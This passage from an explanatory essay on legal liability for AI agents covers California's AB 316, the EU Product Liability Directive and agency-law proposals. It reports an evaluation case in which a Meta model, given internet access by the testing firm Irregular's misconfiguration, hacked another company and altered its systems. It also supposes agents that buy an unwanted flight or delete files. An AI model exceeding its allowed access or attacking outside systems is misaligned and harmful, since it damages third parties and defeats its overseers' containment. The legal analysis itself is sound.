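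AB 316 may change few outcomes, since courts were already unlikely to accept the defence, as the law firm Baker Botts also concluded. But it does remove one of Nissenbaum's four barriers, the habit of blaming the computer.

AB 316 removes a defence but leaves the other barriers, including the foreseeability test, in place. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts might exclude all evidence about the AI system, including evidence on causation, on whether the harm was foreseeable and on the fault of others. The enacted text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly preserves all three. A defendant may therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which is close to Matthias's argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned in *AB 316* (2025), an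 earlier analysis of the bill, that courts may struggle with foreseeability because autonomous systems behave unpredictably.

If the user in the cheesecake case sued the deployer in California, the deployer could not argue that the agent had decided to buy the ticket by itself, but could argue that the user was partly at fault for handing over an unrestricted card. A court that put 30% of the fault on the user might award $840 of a $1,200 fare. The law also applies to users, who can't blame the agent's autonomy if, for example, it pays with their partner's card and the partner sues.

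### Liability without fault in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, deals more directly with harm involving several parties. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide it.

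The directive's preamble also provides an answer to Matthias's argument. Under it, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The directive doesn't cover the plane ticket, however, because the loss is purely financial. It covers death and injury, damage to property that people don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If an agent wiped a home directory, the user might be able to claim for family photographs but not for client files. Companies can't claim under the directive, so a business that lost its live database would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

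Liability without fault requires a defect, even for the losses it covers. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court would have to decide whether an agent that deletes the wrong file once in 2,000 tasks falls short of that standard, and the answer could depend on what the deployer told users to expect. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

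### Agency law without a legal agent

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt looks for guidance in agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another, and in the economic theory of principals and agents, which Chan and colleagues also use. He finds that both describe the problems of information, discretion and loyalty well. But he doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work as well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale.

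The plane ticket shows where enforcement fails. If a human assistant had bought the ticket with the employer's card, the airline could usually keep the money, because the assistant appeared to have authority to buy. The employer could then discipline the assistant or claim the money back for disobeying instructions. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose. The user may have to honour the purchase and can then claim only against the deployer or the developer, whose terms of service may exclude the claim. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to assign liability for what they do.

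Courts don't have to treat the software as a legal person in order to assign responsibility. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay separate an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct to people. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay propose that a court deciding whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional should consider five factors:

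- how far the agent's actions departed from what a human directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles
- whether its designers meant people to rely on it or trust it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- where it operated, for example in a high-risk setting or among vulnerable users

These factors are not yet a recognised legal test. They would be more useful to a court for deciding whether the purchase counts as intentional than for deciding whose intention it was. An agent that buys its user a flight to Japan to get cream cheese has departed far from its instructions, which counts towards treating the purchase as intentional. But the further it departs, the less the purchase reflects what the user, deployer or developer wanted. Gervais and Nay would let a court attribute the intention to any of the three.

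### Meta, Irregular and a hacked company

In a case from August 2026, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, the independent company running the evaluation, had given the model internet access, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The model then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's service. The news site The Information reported that the model also altered the company's internal systems.

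Meta accepted that its model had carried out the hack. It attributed the model's internet access to Irregular, said it was investigating, and promised a full retrospective. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular called the event the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Irregular also said that the model had not escaped a sandbox, that there were "no current open issues", and that it was preparing a white paper on containment. Neither company's statement expressly accepted fault or mentioned compensation.

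At least three parties contributed to the breach. Irregular's misconfiguration let the model reach the internet, Meta's model broke in, and the other company's service had an exploitable weakness. The misconfiguration made it possible for the model to attack a real company, but why it did so depends partly on how Meta trained it. The hacked company isn't to blame just for having a vulnerability, since almost all software has vulnerabilities.

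Irregular's share of the blame depends partly on when the test took place, which the published statements don't say. One mistake may have affected several clients before anyone noticed the problem, but repeating it after Irregular knew would be much harder to excuse. Meta chose Irregular as its tester, so the comparison with negligent hiring applies to Meta too, and judging it fairly would require knowing how carefully it had checked Irregular's containment.

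OpenAI's three roles don't fit the case neatly. Meta was the model developer. Irregular ran the evaluation, so it resembled both a deployer and a user, but it was working for Meta. Under Singapore's approach, the hacked company could reasonably hold Irregular responsible as the organisation operating the agent, and perhaps Meta as the organisation that commissioned the work. California's AB 316 would prevent both from arguing as a defence that the model had acted autonomously. But Meta publicly blamed another company rather than the model, and AB 316 still allows a defendant to present evidence of somebody else's fault.
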